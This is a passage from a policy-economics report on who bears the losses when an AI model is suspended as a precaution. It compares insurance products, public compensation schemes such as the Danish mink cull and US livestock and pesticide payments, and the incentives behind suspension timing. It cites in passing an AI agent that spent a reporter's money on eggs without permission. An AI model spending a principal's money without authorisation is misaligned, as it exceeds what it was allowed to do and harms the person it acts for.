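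These changes matter less to the customer of a suspended model than the headlines suggest. General liability insurance pays when the policyholder injures other people or damages their property, and it never covered the policyholder's own lost income. The exclusions could still hurt the claims-handling firm indirectly if the insurance companies that hired it sued over late claims. The firm would then claim on its professional liability policy, and an exclusion like Berkley's might apply because the firm's service incorporates AI, even though the delay happened because the AI was unavailable.

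Some insurers have instead added explicit AI cover to their policies. CFC (2026) announced such wording for seven of its policies in June. According to Coverager's *CFC adds affirmative AI coverage across insurance portfolio*, the changes deal with risks such as false statements by a model, AI-generated content and model drift (a gradual decline in performance). Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgage applications and insures its performance. Armilla, a Canadian company, arranges cover for AI systems that perform below an agreed standard.

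These products all insure against bad output. If a mortgage tool approves too many bad loans, the insurer can compare its error rate with the agreed one and pay for the difference. A tool that has been off for 18 days makes no errors in that time, so this comparison would not lead to a payment. A policy could define unavailability as a failure to perform, but the public descriptions of these products do not mention it.

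The specialist policies are also small for a large developer. CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. On the earlier estimate, losing 1 percent of its revenue over 18 days would cost Anthropic about $23 million, so a loss of about 1 or 2 percent would exhaust even a policy that covered suspensions.

### Cover for a model that is unavailable

Insurers recognise the risk of losing access to AI. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that lists four ways AI could cause a loss, including an outage at a critical AI provider. The report does not identify which policy would pay for each. Chubb, another insurer, advises companies to check whether their interruption cover includes an outage at an AI vendor.

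The most promising products are parametric. The insurer pays a predetermined amount when a measurable event occurs, so the customer does not have to prove its lost profit. In August 2026 AIG launched a parametric policy for cloud outages, with a two-hour waiting period and no deductible after that (Carrier Management, 2026). It also covers outages of software that customers use over the internet, a description that fits a hosted AI model. So far AIG sells it only in the United States, as an addition to its own cyber policies.

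AIG developed the policy with Parametrix, which sells similar cover separately. Parametrix's *Critical Systems Outage Insurance* offers waiting periods from two hours and limits of up to $150 million. The company has monitored AI services as well as cloud platforms since 2024. Parametrix (2024) recorded more than 50 interruptions of ChatGPT in 2023, which lasted two and a half hours on average, so an ordinary policy with an eight-hour waiting period would have paid for few of them.

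Parametric cover might pay for a suspension because downtime triggers the payout and can be measured without deciding who was at fault. But neither company's public description covers government orders or deliberate withdrawals, and the contracts may exclude them. Even if they don't, a monitor that checks whether Anthropic's service responds would have found it working throughout June 2026, because the other Claude models were still available. AWS's service credits have the same weakness. A customer that depends on a single model would need a policy that names it.

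The fixed payment may also differ greatly from the actual loss. If a policy paid $10,000 a day, the claims-handling firm would recover half of its lost profit, while a competitor with a tested fallback might receive the same amount despite losing nothing. But the competitor would have no reason to neglect its fallback, because a working fallback would not reduce the payment.

### When one suspension produces thousands of claims

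Insurance works best when losses happen to different customers at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the claims-handling firm for $450,000 each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a claim every year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $4.5 million in total. It would face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so a reserve of about $9 million would nearly always be enough.

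Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms use the same model, which has a 1 percent chance of suspension each year. The average cost is still $4.5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $450 million in the other, so it needs access to about $450 million at all times. If investors want an 8 percent annual return for putting that money at risk, they will require $36 million a year, eight times the expected claims. Each firm would then pay about $40,500 a year for cover that pays out an average of $4,500 a year.

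An insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes, because a suspension and a hurricane are unlikely to happen in the same year. This is one reason supplier cover exists. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, said insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". He was talking about a faulty model, but a suspension is more certain to cause many losses at once, because it cuts off all of a model's users, while a flaw may harm only some of them.

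Insurers also cannot easily measure their exposure. An insurer knows which of its customers have buildings in Florida, but usually not which rely on Claude, and some customers do not know whether they rely on it. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which found that insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI.

Insurers protect themselves mainly by setting low limits. The kendo association's policy halves its supplier limit, from £100,000 to £50,000, if the loss results from a cloud failure at Amazon, Microsoft, Google or IBM that lasts more than 72 hours. An 18-day outage of a model on Amazon's Bedrock could fall under this lower limit, even if it was accidental. After the CrowdStrike outage, which affected many businesses, insurance was expected to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the largest companies' losses. For some other disasters that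 strike many policyholders at once, such as terrorist attacks, governments have agreed to back the insurers.

### The claims-handling firm under two policies

Two invented policies show how insurance payments for the firm's $450,000 loss could be very different. Policy A covers the withdrawal of a model named in the policy, whether by the developer or a government. It has a 24-hour waiting period, a $10,000 deductible and a $300,000 limit, and it covers the cost of switching. It never pays for profit lost during the waiting period, even when the suspension lasts longer.

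The waiting period excludes the first day's lost profit of $20,000, leaving $340,000. Adding the $90,000 in switching costs gives $430,000, or $420,000 after the deductible. The policy limit caps the payment at $300,000, so the firm bears $150,000 of its $450,000 loss. The insurer could take over the firm's claim against the developer, but under the standard contracts that claim is worth $36,000 at most.

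Policy B pays nothing for a precautionary suspension, although its total limit of $1 million makes it look more generous. It covers supplier failures only if they are unintentional and unplanned, and only up to $200,000. The firm would have received the full $200,000 if a hardware fault had taken the same model offline for the same 18 days.

Policy A would also cost much more. The rate worked out above assumes that 1,000 firms depend on one model and that the insurer's capital backs no other business. At that rate, $300,000 of cover would cost $27,000 a year. The firm might prefer to spend that money to keep a second model tested and ready, which would also protect it in an ordinary outage.

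## Could a public fund pay, and how have such funds worked?

A public fund could cover losses that courts, contracts and insurers leave with customers, and governments already run similar schemes for farmers. Most of these schemes pay only for the destroyed animal or the banned product, but a deployer's loss is nearly all lost profit. Denmark did pay for lost profit after it told farmers to kill every mink in the country in 2020. It expects the total cost to be almost 29 billion kroner (about €3.9 billion), and some farmers are still waiting to be paid.

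### What lawmakers would have to decide

Lawmakers would first have to decide what triggers payment. It could be every precautionary suspension, only those that a government orders, or only those that prove mistaken. Paying after every suspension would be fastest, because nobody would have to establish whether the danger was real. But if voluntary suspensions counted, a developer retiring an old model could call that a safety measure so that the fund would compensate its customers.

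A public fund would also need rules on who qualifies. The developer has the weakest case, since it built the model and could have tested it more thoroughly. Deployers had no say in the suspension and can lose far more than they paid for the model. Individual users may lose so little that assessing their claims would cost more than the claims are worth.

Paying the full loss would create moral hazard, but a very small payment might not keep deployers in business. Lawmakers could also require, for example, that claimants take basic precautions and claim on any insurance first.

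The money could come from taxes or from a levy on developers. Taxpayers benefit when a suspension prevents a disaster, which is a reason to charge them. A levy would charge the companies that create the risk and could be higher for a developer with a poor safety record.

### Paying farmers to report sick sheep

Payments for culled livestock are the closest existing example, because governments use them partly to find out about disease. A farmer with a sick animal can report it or quietly sell it. A developer that finds a worrying flaw in its model has a similar choice, and reporting the problem can cost either of them money.

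The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) pays owners an amount based on market value for animals it requires them to destroy. It also pays for some voluntary culls. In a rule on chronic wasting disease, a fatal illness of deer and elk, APHIS (2002) said payment would encourage owners to destroy infected captive herds.

Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs*, tested whether farmers respond to the size of such payments. They studied scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats that takes months or years to show symptoms. The US government paid farmers for infected sheep from 1952 to 1992. Payments started at $25 for an ordinary sheep and $75 for a registered one, and by 1979 a registered sheep brought up to $300.

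Kuchler and Hamm compared the number of confirmed cases each year with the maximum payment relative to the market price of lambs. When the relative payment was 1 percent higher, confirmed cases rose by about 1.75 percent in the short run and 3.39 percent over nearly two years. The short-run response was slightly weaker, at 1.55 percent, in periods when reporting one infected sheep meant that officials destroyed the whole flock. In 1993 the government offered farmers a final payment before ending the scheme, and confirmed cases more than doubled.

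The study relies on a single national series with no control group, so another change at the same time could explain part of the pattern. The jump in 1993 makes the link with payment more convincing, because farmers knew that year was their last chance to be paid.

The scheme never eradicated scrapie, and the increase in reports did not mean there was less disease. Kuchler and Hamm reasoned that if the scheme had been working, infected sheep would have become harder to find and higher payments would have produced fewer extra reports. According to the American sheep industry's association (ASI, 2024), a later programme has nearly eliminated scrapie.

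A generous payment can also make an infected animal worth more than a healthy one. Kuchler and Hamm pointed out that farmers who knew how to spread a disease could profit from doing so, but thought this unlikely with scrapie because even scientists did not understand how it spread. An AI developer could profit from a generous payment just by testing less, without creating a flaw on purpose.

### Bird flu and the farms that caught it twice

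The US bird-flu scheme shows how a government can add conditions to compensation after starting with too few. According to the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), APHIS paid poultry owners in full during the outbreak of 2014 and 2015, whether or not they had a plan for keeping the virus out. From 2016, larger farms had to state that they had such a plan and were following it. From 2018, state officials audited the plans every two years, but they checked only the paperwork.

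The virus returned in 2022. By November 2024, APHIS had paid $1.25 billion in that outbreak, including about $227 million for premises infected more than once. Sixty-seven commercial farms had been infected at least twice, and 19 of them three or more times. APHIS concluded that a paper audit often did not show how well a farm was carrying out its plan.

Since 31 December 2024, a commercial farm that has had the virus must pass an on-site audit before it restocks, or it cannot claim for the new birds. Farms near an outbreak must pass one before bringing in more birds. APHIS also refuses to pay for later infections in the same outbreak if the owner has not made the corrections recommended in the audit.

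Wild birds were the main source of the virus, and APHIS accepts that a farm can be infected again even with a perfect plan, so the repeat infections do not prove that owners became careless because the government was paying. An AI fund would also struggle to tell bad luck from neglect. Instead of accepting a written plan, though, it could at least check that a deployer's fallback works, for instance by watching the claims-handling firm process a day's files without its main model.

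### Denmark's mink

In early November 2020, the government of Denmark, then the world's largest producer of mink fur, announced that farmers must kill all their mink because it feared that a mutated coronavirus in the animals would spread to people. Farmers killed more than 15 million, and the government paid them to hurry. dknyt's *Minkavlere får forhøjet bonus for at slå mink hurtigt ihjel* reported a bonus of 30 kroner for each mink killed before 19 November, and 40 kroner in seven northern municipalities where farmers had finished a week earlier.

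The Danish government had no legal power to order the killing of healthy mink nationwide, according to Euronews' *Danish PM Frederiksen's COVID-19 mink cull order had no legal basis* (2022). The German broadcaster DW reported that an official inquiry later criticised Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen's office for actions that led to "clearly illegal instructions to authorities". Parliament passed a law granting the power in December 2020, after most of the damage was done. In January 2021, lawmakers agreed on compensation of nearly 19 billion kroner, according to The Independent.

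A narrower cull would have cost much less. Before the national order, the food minister, Jensen, and a senior official, Veje, estimated that killing mink only in the infected areas would require about 0.6 billion kroner in compensation in 2020. The full cost would have been higher, because the estimate left out cleaning and any later outbreaks.

Denmark's food ministry, the Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2025), expects costs to total 28.96 billion kroner. Compensation for closing businesses accounts for 17.26 billion of this, including 4 billion for trades that depended on the mink farms. Other compensation and the demolition of farm buildings account for about 4.3 billion each, and administration for 3.1 billion.

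The payments to related trades are the nearest precedent for paying deployers, because those trades lost income when the government closed other businesses. Most livestock schemes would not have compensated them.

Compensation for closed businesses was originally expected to cost 12.9 billion kroner. In October 2025 the ministry told parliament that the estimate had risen to about 17.3 billion. The increase came from the difficulty of predicting what the claims would be worth, not from new recipients or a change in the method of calculation.

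Assessing the claims has also been slow. Records of the Danish parliament, Folketinget, showed in January 2025 that officials had yet to rule on about 80 percent of the farmers' claims. B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026) reported that the last cases should now close in the third quarter of 2028, nearly eight years after the cull. The European Commission had refused to extend its approval for the payments, which delayed them by at least six months.

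Much of the difficulty comes from compensating for future losses. A Danish order of October 2025 from the Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri covers lost earnings and idle capacity from 2021 to the end of 2030. But the government has since decided that mink farming must stop by August 2029, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen stopper al minkavl i Danmark* (2026). Some of the money may therefore replace profits that farmers could not have earned. An AI fund that compensated a developer for lost future sales would face a harder problem, because it would have to guess how long the developer's model would have stayed competitive.

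Denmark may also have paid far more than the law required. According to a report on the news site Zetland, cited in a parliamentary question by Zenia Stampe, the business ministry estimated during the negotiations that courts would award the industry slightly over 4 billion kroner, plus 2 to 3 billion for the mink killed in 2020. If that is right, politics shaped the settlement more than property law did. The government was in a poor position to bargain because farmers had already obeyed an order it had no power to give. A fund with rules written in advance would have avoided negotiating compensation from that position.

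Denmark had been less generous to poultry farmers. Between 2010 and 2020 it paid them 14.4 million kroner in total after bird flu outbreaks, the Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2021) told parliament. The payments covered destroyed animals and eggs but only 20 percent of operating losses.

### Banned pesticides

Congress has both accepted and refused responsibility for the cost of precautionary pesticide bans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can suspend a pesticide to prevent an imminent hazard, then decide whether to cancel its registration permanently. EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988) explains that the agency once had to compensate everyone who still held a product it had suspended and cancelled, including the manufacturer. The payments came from the agency's own operating budget.

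In 1988 Congress stopped automatic payments to everyone except end users, such as farmers, and moved the cost to a general Treasury fund. Manufacturers and dealers now get public money only if Congress votes for it specifically, except for some dealers whose supplier has gone bankrupt. Sellers must refund their customers unless they said in writing at the time of sale that they would not. The statute also bars the general payment to a company that knew its product was unsafe and kept making it without promptly telling the EPA.

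The EPA applied these rules after August 2024, when it suspended the weedkiller DCPA because of risks to unborn babies. It cancelled the product that October. Farmers could claim the cost of the weedkiller they still had, up to its market value, but EPA instructions exclude crop losses and every other cost. The agency also deducts any refund the farmer receives from the manufacturer. Under the same rules, the claims-handling firm could recover some of its prepaid fee but none of its $450,000 loss.

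The pesticide scheme also pays only if the EPA goes on to cancel the product. That condition is reasonable for a weedkiller, because a farmer can use the remaining stock once the EPA lifts a mistaken suspension. But customers of an AI service can't store 18 days of access for later. If lawmakers applied the same condition to AI, customers would get nothing from the fund after a short suspension like that of Fable 5.

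Some economists worried that the old scheme discouraged the EPA from acting, because every payment left less money for its other work. Kuchler and Hamm counted three pesticides that the agency withdrew while it still had to pay everyone, and said it was unknown whether funding the payments differently would have led to more withdrawals. Later events give little support to the worry. A 1988 law removed the cost from the EPA's budget, but emergency suspensions did not become common. The DCPA order was the first in nearly 40 years, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*. However, the same law made the agency review old pesticides much faster, which may have reduced the need for emergency orders.

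### Government backing for insurers

A government can also leave the claims to insurers and promise to cover their largest losses. This would ease the main obstacle to private insurance, which is having enough money available to pay thousands of claims at once.

The United States took this approach after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires commercial insurers to offer the cover. After an attack the Treasury certifies as terrorism, each insurer bears losses up to 20 percent of its annual premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. If the industry's total losses exceed $200 million, the government pays 80 percent of the rest. The law caps the losses it covers at $100 billion a year and lets the Treasury recover some of the money through a surcharge on policyholders.

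Suppose the insurer in the earlier example owed $450 million to 1,000 firms after one model's suspension, and collected $500 million a year in relevant premiums. Under the same formula, it would pay the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $350 million, or $170 million, and the government would pay the other $280 million.

The Act covers only losses from an attack, and only those that the underlying policies already insure. An AI version would need a trigger that included precautionary suspensions, and insurers would have to write policies that paid for them. If policies still required an accidental failure, precautionary suspensions would produce no insured losses for the government to cover.

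Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance for nuclear accidents. If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.

This money compensates members of the public harmed by an accident. It also covers liability for a "precautionary evacuation", in which officials move people away from an imminent radiation danger before any accident happens. The Act does not cover the owner's lost electricity sales if a regulator shuts down a reactor that turns out to be safe, or the losses of a factory that relied on its electricity.

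### Proposals for AI funds

Some recent writing considers funds to compensate people for harm that a running AI system causes, but not for losses from suspending one. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses a no-fault scheme for people harmed by AI agents. One of its examples is an agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. No-fault schemes are attractive because they can pay victims quickly, without requiring them to prove who was responsible.

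Tran looks at vaccine-injury and nuclear schemes as models for AI harm that crosses borders, and leaves aside deployers' own losses. A fund built on that design would pay someone injured by a medical chatbot, but not a clinic that lost access to the chatbot when it was suspended.

Tran also doubts whether public money should support private technological risk without a clear public benefit like that of vaccination. This is a good objection to compensating a developer for selling a dangerous product, but a weaker one to compensating deployers, who lose money when a system is suspended to protect the public.

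A suspension fund would be easier to run than a harm fund in one way. Everyone would know which model was off and for how long, whereas a person harmed by a chatbot may struggle to show that its advice caused an injury. But losses would be harder to measure, because a deployer has to estimate the profit it would have made, while an injured person can usually produce medical bills.

### A fund that pays 70 percent

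Suppose lawmakers set up a fund that pays deployers 70 percent of their lost profit and switching costs after a precautionary suspension. A public agency certifies that the suspension was a precaution and not a business decision. Developers pay for the fund through a levy on their sales but cannot claim from it.

The claims-handling firm lost $450,000, so it would receive $315,000 and bear $135,000 itself. Bearing part of the loss is meant to ensure the firm still has a reason to keep a fallback. If the developer also refunded the $36,000 fee for the 18 days and the fund deducted this from its payment, as the EPA does with pesticide refunds, the fund would pay $279,000.

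If 1,000 such firms depended on the model, the fund would owe them $315 million before any deductions. With a 1 percent chance of suspension each year, the average cost would be $3.15 million a year. A levy of about 0.44 percent on the firms' $720 million annual spending on the model would cover this, adding roughly $260 to each firm's monthly bill of $60,000. On the assumptions used earlier, a private insurer that had to keep the full amount available would charge each firm about $28,000 a year for the same cover.

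The levy looks cheap because the government can borrow after a suspension instead of holding $315 million in reserve. If the suspension came after five years, the fund would have collected less than $16 million and need to borrow about $299 million. At the original rate, developers would take 95 years to repay it, even without interest. Repaying it in ten years would require a levy of more than 4 percent while customers were deciding whether to trust the model again. The 1 percent chance is invented, and one large suspension in 2026 is too little evidence to set a better figure.

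Lawmakers could borrow an idea from Price-Anderson and collect most of the money from all developers after a suspension. Rivals that gained customers from the suspension would then help compensate the customers it harmed. But the AI industry has far fewer large developers than the United States has reactors. Five developers sharing the cost equally would each owe $63 million, and one of them would be the company whose model was suspended.

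Assessing 1,000 claims would be expensive too. Denmark expects to spend 1.6 billion kroner, about 9 percent of the compensation for closed businesses, on the secretariat and valuation panels that decide its mink claims. At the same rate, the AI fund would spend about $29 million on assessment, or $29,000 per firm.

A simple formula would be faster, much as the EU paid vegetable growers by weight. The fund could pay 8.75 times the normal model fee for each day lost, which would give the claims-handling firm exactly $315,000. But another firm might pay the same fees to draft internal newsletters, lose almost nothing and receive the same payment. The formula would also pay more to firms that had chosen an expensive model, regardless of their losses.

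A fund would also have to decide whether to cover foreign customers. The order against Fable 5 was aimed at foreign nationals, so a fund limited to American firms would have excluded many of the people the government had deliberately cut off. Including them would require American taxpayers or developers to compensate businesses abroad for a decision made to protect the United States. Canada or Germany could set up a fund for its own firms, but it would then be paying for a suspension it had not ordered and could not end.

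## Does the division of losses change how soon a system is switched off?

The division of losses probably affects how soon a system is switched off, but nobody has measured by how much. In theory, decision-makers will wait too long if they bear a larger share of the losses from a suspension than of the harm from leaving the system on, and will act too readily if the reverse is true. Product recalls, the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX and the closure of European airspace in 2010 all show signs of this. But in each case people were also unsure how great the danger was, and that uncertainty could explain much of what they did.

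### When is a suspension worth its cost?

A suspension has a total cost of C and would prevent harm H if the danger is real, which has probability p. As in the earlier example of 1,000 firms, society gains from the suspension when the average harm prevented, pH, is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/H.

The person who decides may bear only a share s of the cost C and a share h of the harm H. They then gain from suspending the system only when p × hH is greater than sC, or equivalently when p exceeds (s/h) × (C/H). Someone who bears 5 percent of both will suspend at the same point as someone who bears all of both, because only the ratio between the shares matters.

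Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspension costs $1 billion and the harm it would prevent if the system is dangerous is $50 billion. Society then gains from suspending once the probability of danger exceeds 2 percent. The developer would bear 30 percent of the cost, mostly in lost sales, but only 5 percent of the harm, because many victims could not prove a claim against it and it could go bankrupt. If it weighs only its own losses, it waits until the probability reaches 12 percent.

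A regulator might bear 10 percent of the cost of suspending a system and 50 percent of the harm from leaving it on. These shares stand for complaints and blame, since officials don't personally bear either loss. With these shares, the regulator suspends the system once the chance of harm reaches 0.4 percent.

Both the developer and the regulator can make decisions that lose more than they save. When the probability of harm is 5 percent, the developer leaves the system running to avoid a $1 billion cost, which exposes society to an average harm of $2.5 billion. When the probability is 1 percent, the regulator suspends the system at a cost of $1 billion to prevent an average harm of $500 million.

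The thresholds move when the law changes who pays:

| Who decides | Share of cost (s) | Share of harm (h) | Acts when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Developer | 30% | 5% | 12% |
| Developer that must compensate every customer | 100% | 5% | 40% |
| Developer liable for more of the harm | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Regulator | 10% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Regulator that feels half of the cost | 50% | 50% | 2% |
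| Regulator that feels all of the cost | 100% | 50% | 4% |

The third row shows a drawback of making developers compensate their customers. If a developer had to cover every loss from a voluntary suspension, and its liability for harm stayed the same, it would wait to suspend the system until the danger was 40 percent likely. Making the developer liable for more of the harm would bring that threshold back down.

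Nobody knows p, and two honest experts could disagree about it by a factor of ten, which matters more than most of the differences in the table. The formula also assumes that a suspension prevents all of the harm, and that the system must be suspended now or not at all.

In practice, a decision-maker can often wait for more evidence. Suppose the suspension lasts 18 days and costs the $1 billion, or about $56 million a day, and a test due in three days will settle whether the danger is real. At a probability of 5 percent, the formula implies suspending at once. But if the harm is equally likely to strike on any day of the coming year, leaving the system on for three more days adds only about $21 million of average harm, while switching it off for those days costs about $167 million. Waiting for the test is better for everyone, unless attackers already know about the flaw and could use it that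 week.

### A fallback that the firm would no longer buy

Compensating customers can also stop them from preparing for a suspension. Suppose the claims-handling firm faces a 20 percent chance of a suspension each year. For $50,000 a year, it could keep a second model tested and ready, which would cut its loss in a suspension from $450,000 to $100,000. Its average annual loss would fall from $90,000 to $20,000. That $70,000 saving exceeds the second model's cost, so the firm should buy it.

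If a public fund pays 70 percent of any loss, the firm would bear $135,000 of a suspension without the fallback and $30,000 with it. The fallback would then save the firm an average of only $21,000 a year, so the firm will not spend $50,000 on it. The other $49,000 of the saving would have gone to the fund. If 1,000 firms made the same choice, they and the fund would together be $20 million a year worse off. On these figures, any fund that paid more than about 29 percent of losses would deter the firm from paying for the fallback.

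The 20 percent chance is far higher than the 1 percent used in the earlier insurance and fund examples. At 1 percent, the fallback would save $3,500 a year, and no firm would buy it for suspensions alone, whether or not a fund existed. The fallback pays for itself only if the yearly chance of suspension exceeds about 14 percent. The threshold would be lower in practice, because a second model also helps during ordinary outages, which are much more common.

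Fallbacks also let officials suspend a system on weaker evidence, because they reduce the cost of suspension. In the example of 1,000 firms, suspending was worthwhile above a probability of 5 percent. If every firm had a fallback, the suspension would cost $100 million instead of $450 million, and the threshold would fall to 1.1 percent.

If customers have no fallback, an AI system is expensive to switch off, which makes suspension less likely. A developer might therefore prefer its customers to depend completely on the system.

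### Is it better to pay the losers or not?

Economists have argued about a similar problem with land since at least the 1980s. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro asked in *The Taking of Land* (1984) whether a government that takes land should compensate the owner, considering only whether resources are used efficiently. They found that if what the owner builds doesn't affect which land the government takes, paying nothing is efficient and full compensation is not.

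For example, suppose an owner can spend $300,000 on a warehouse that would be worth $400,000, with an even chance that the government will take the site for a road. The warehouse is worth $200,000 on average, so building it is a waste. An owner who expects full compensation will build it anyway, because the owner gets $400,000 either way. The claims-handling firm does much the same when it relies on the fund and goes without a fallback.

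Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro found that neither full nor zero compensation is generally efficient when owners can influence the government's choice. An AI suspension looks more like this case, since officials are likely to consider how many businesses depend on the model.

Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputed that the problem exists, finding that the compensation rule does not affect how much owners invest. But the landowners in that analysis also authorise how much land the government acquires. This might describe a town voting on a new park, but the claims-handling firm has no vote on whether officials suspend its model.

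The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow made the broadest case against compensation. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, he argued that uncertainty about what the government will do resembles other kinds of uncertainty, which people normally leave to the market. A firm that might lose its model to a government order could insure, keep a fallback or charge its clients more for the risk, just as it would prepare for a fire. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, he concluded that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance also makes people careless, because relief shields them from some of the effects of their own choices.

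Adler points out in *Legal Transitions* that this argument holds only if the policy change is desirable and private insurance markets work. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI, because some suspensions will be unwise or unlawful and standard insurance policies exclude most deliberate shutdowns. The claims-handling firm therefore mostly cannot buy the insurance Kaplow recommends. It can still buy a fallback, so that part of the argument applies.

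In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the Harvard law professor Frank Michelman described the harm done when a government doesn't compensate people who lose from its measures. Those people are distressed because they feel that the state has sacrificed them, others fear being next, and both groups invest less. Michelman called these effects "demoralization costs", and he called the time, effort and money needed to compensate people "settlement costs". He argued that the government should pay compensation when settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs, and should drop a measure if both are higher than its net benefit.

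For AI, a little evidence bears on each side of that comparison. Some Italian firms' share prices fell during the 2023 ChatGPT block, which may have been a demoralization cost if investors feared further blocks. Denmark's mink scheme shows how high settlement costs can get when a government tries to compensate for lost profit. Kaplow's argument therefore seems stronger for a large company that can keep a second model ready. Michelman's seems stronger for a small company that cannot, especially if valuing its claim costs little.

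### Do officials respond to the bill?

Compensation might make governments more careful, even if it makes customers careless, because a government that has to pay for the losses it causes would act only when the benefits exceed those losses. The law professor Christopher Serkin describes this as a common argument for expanding compensation, and says a common reply is that governments respond to political consequences, not money. He concludes that US takings law should treat local governments differently from higher levels of government.

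The reply is especially strong for US federal agencies. The federal government usually pays damages from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account, and not from the budget of the agency that made the mistake. If Anthropic had won compensation for the June 2026 order, the Commerce Department might not have had to cut its own budget.

A large payment could still embarrass officials or leave less money for programmes that voters like. But compensation could also make suspensions easier to impose, because a developer's customers are likely to complain less loudly if they expect to be compensated than if they expect to bear their own losses. That would lower the regulator's s in the table above, making it act sooner. The history of US pesticide suspensions, described earlier, does not show which effect is larger.

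### What product recalls show about timing

A developer considering a voluntary suspension is in much the same position as a manufacturer considering a voluntary recall. A recall costs the manufacturer money immediately, while the harm from waiting would fall mainly on customers.

Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) found in *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* that carmakers took longer to recall vehicles when the defect was more severe. If companies weighed harm as society does, they would recall the most dangerous cars fastest. The carmakers may have been reluctant to admit serious defects, but severe problems may also take longer to investigate. Investors punished companies that delayed, which ought to encourage earlier recalls.

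*Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence that cost affects when companies act. It examined 3,117 car recalls in the United States between 1966 and 2013 and found that 73 percent of them came in clusters. The first company's share price fell by up to 67 percent more than the share prices of companies that followed in the same cluster. A carmaker therefore has a reason to wait for a rival to go first. There are other possible explanations. Carmakers that share a supplier may have recalled the same defective part, and the first recall may have surprised investors more. Still, an AI developer that suspends its model alone would face the same problem, since its customers can move to rivals that are still running.

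Cost is not the only influence. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 medical product recalls. Companies with women on their boards recalled the most dangerous products 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, a delay about a third shorter. The study cannot prove that the directors caused the difference, but it suggests that companies facing similar costs can behave quite differently depending on who makes the decision.

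General Motors' faulty ignition switch shows how hard it is to separate the causes in a single case. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM had known about the slipping for about a decade when it began recalling cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to the defect. In 2005 GM had rejected a fix costing less than a dollar a car because it saw no acceptable business case. The company seemed to be putting its own costs first, but Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated for GM, found that staff had classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience because they did not understand that it disabled the airbags. In the formula's terms, they badly underestimated H, so even a small cost seemed too high.

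### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told pilots how to respond and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem.

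Fifteen crashes spread over several decades probably made a delay of a few months look tolerable, as in the example of the three-day test. But an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the EU's regulator did so on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March after receiving new evidence linking the two crashes. Boeing's chief executive had reportedly called President Trump to argue that the aircraft was safe.

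The order in which countries acted partly fits the theory. The United States had the most to lose because Boeing is a major American employer and exporter, and its regulator was among the last to act. This shows that a regulator does not always have a low threshold, since an agency close to an industry may feel much more than 10 percent of the cost. But China acted first, even though its airlines had the most 737 MAX aircraft of any country, nearly 100. It may have expected Boeing to cover its airlines' losses, or the trade dispute with Washington may have made the decision easier. The FAA also said it was waiting for data, which is reasonable for a regulator. The Chinese and American orders came only two days apart, so it is impossible to tell from this case which of these factors mattered most.

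The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. In January 2020, Boeing put its costs at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation and concessions to airlines. Southwest Airlines said the grounding had reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million, and it reached a confidential settlement with Boeing for part of its losses. Other businesses and workers had less bargaining power. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages, announced 2,800 layoffs. The Southwest pilots' union sued Boeing over more than $100 million in lost pay.

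Airlines were compensated much better than customers of a suspended AI model could expect to be under standard contracts. They had ordered thousands of aircraft that Boeing still hoped to deliver, so Boeing needed to keep them happy. Expecting to compensate them gave Boeing a reason to resist a grounding, as in the third row of the table. But Boeing also had a lot to lose from another crash. If it weighed both possible losses, its main error was probably believing that another crash was unlikely.

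### The ash cloud of 2010

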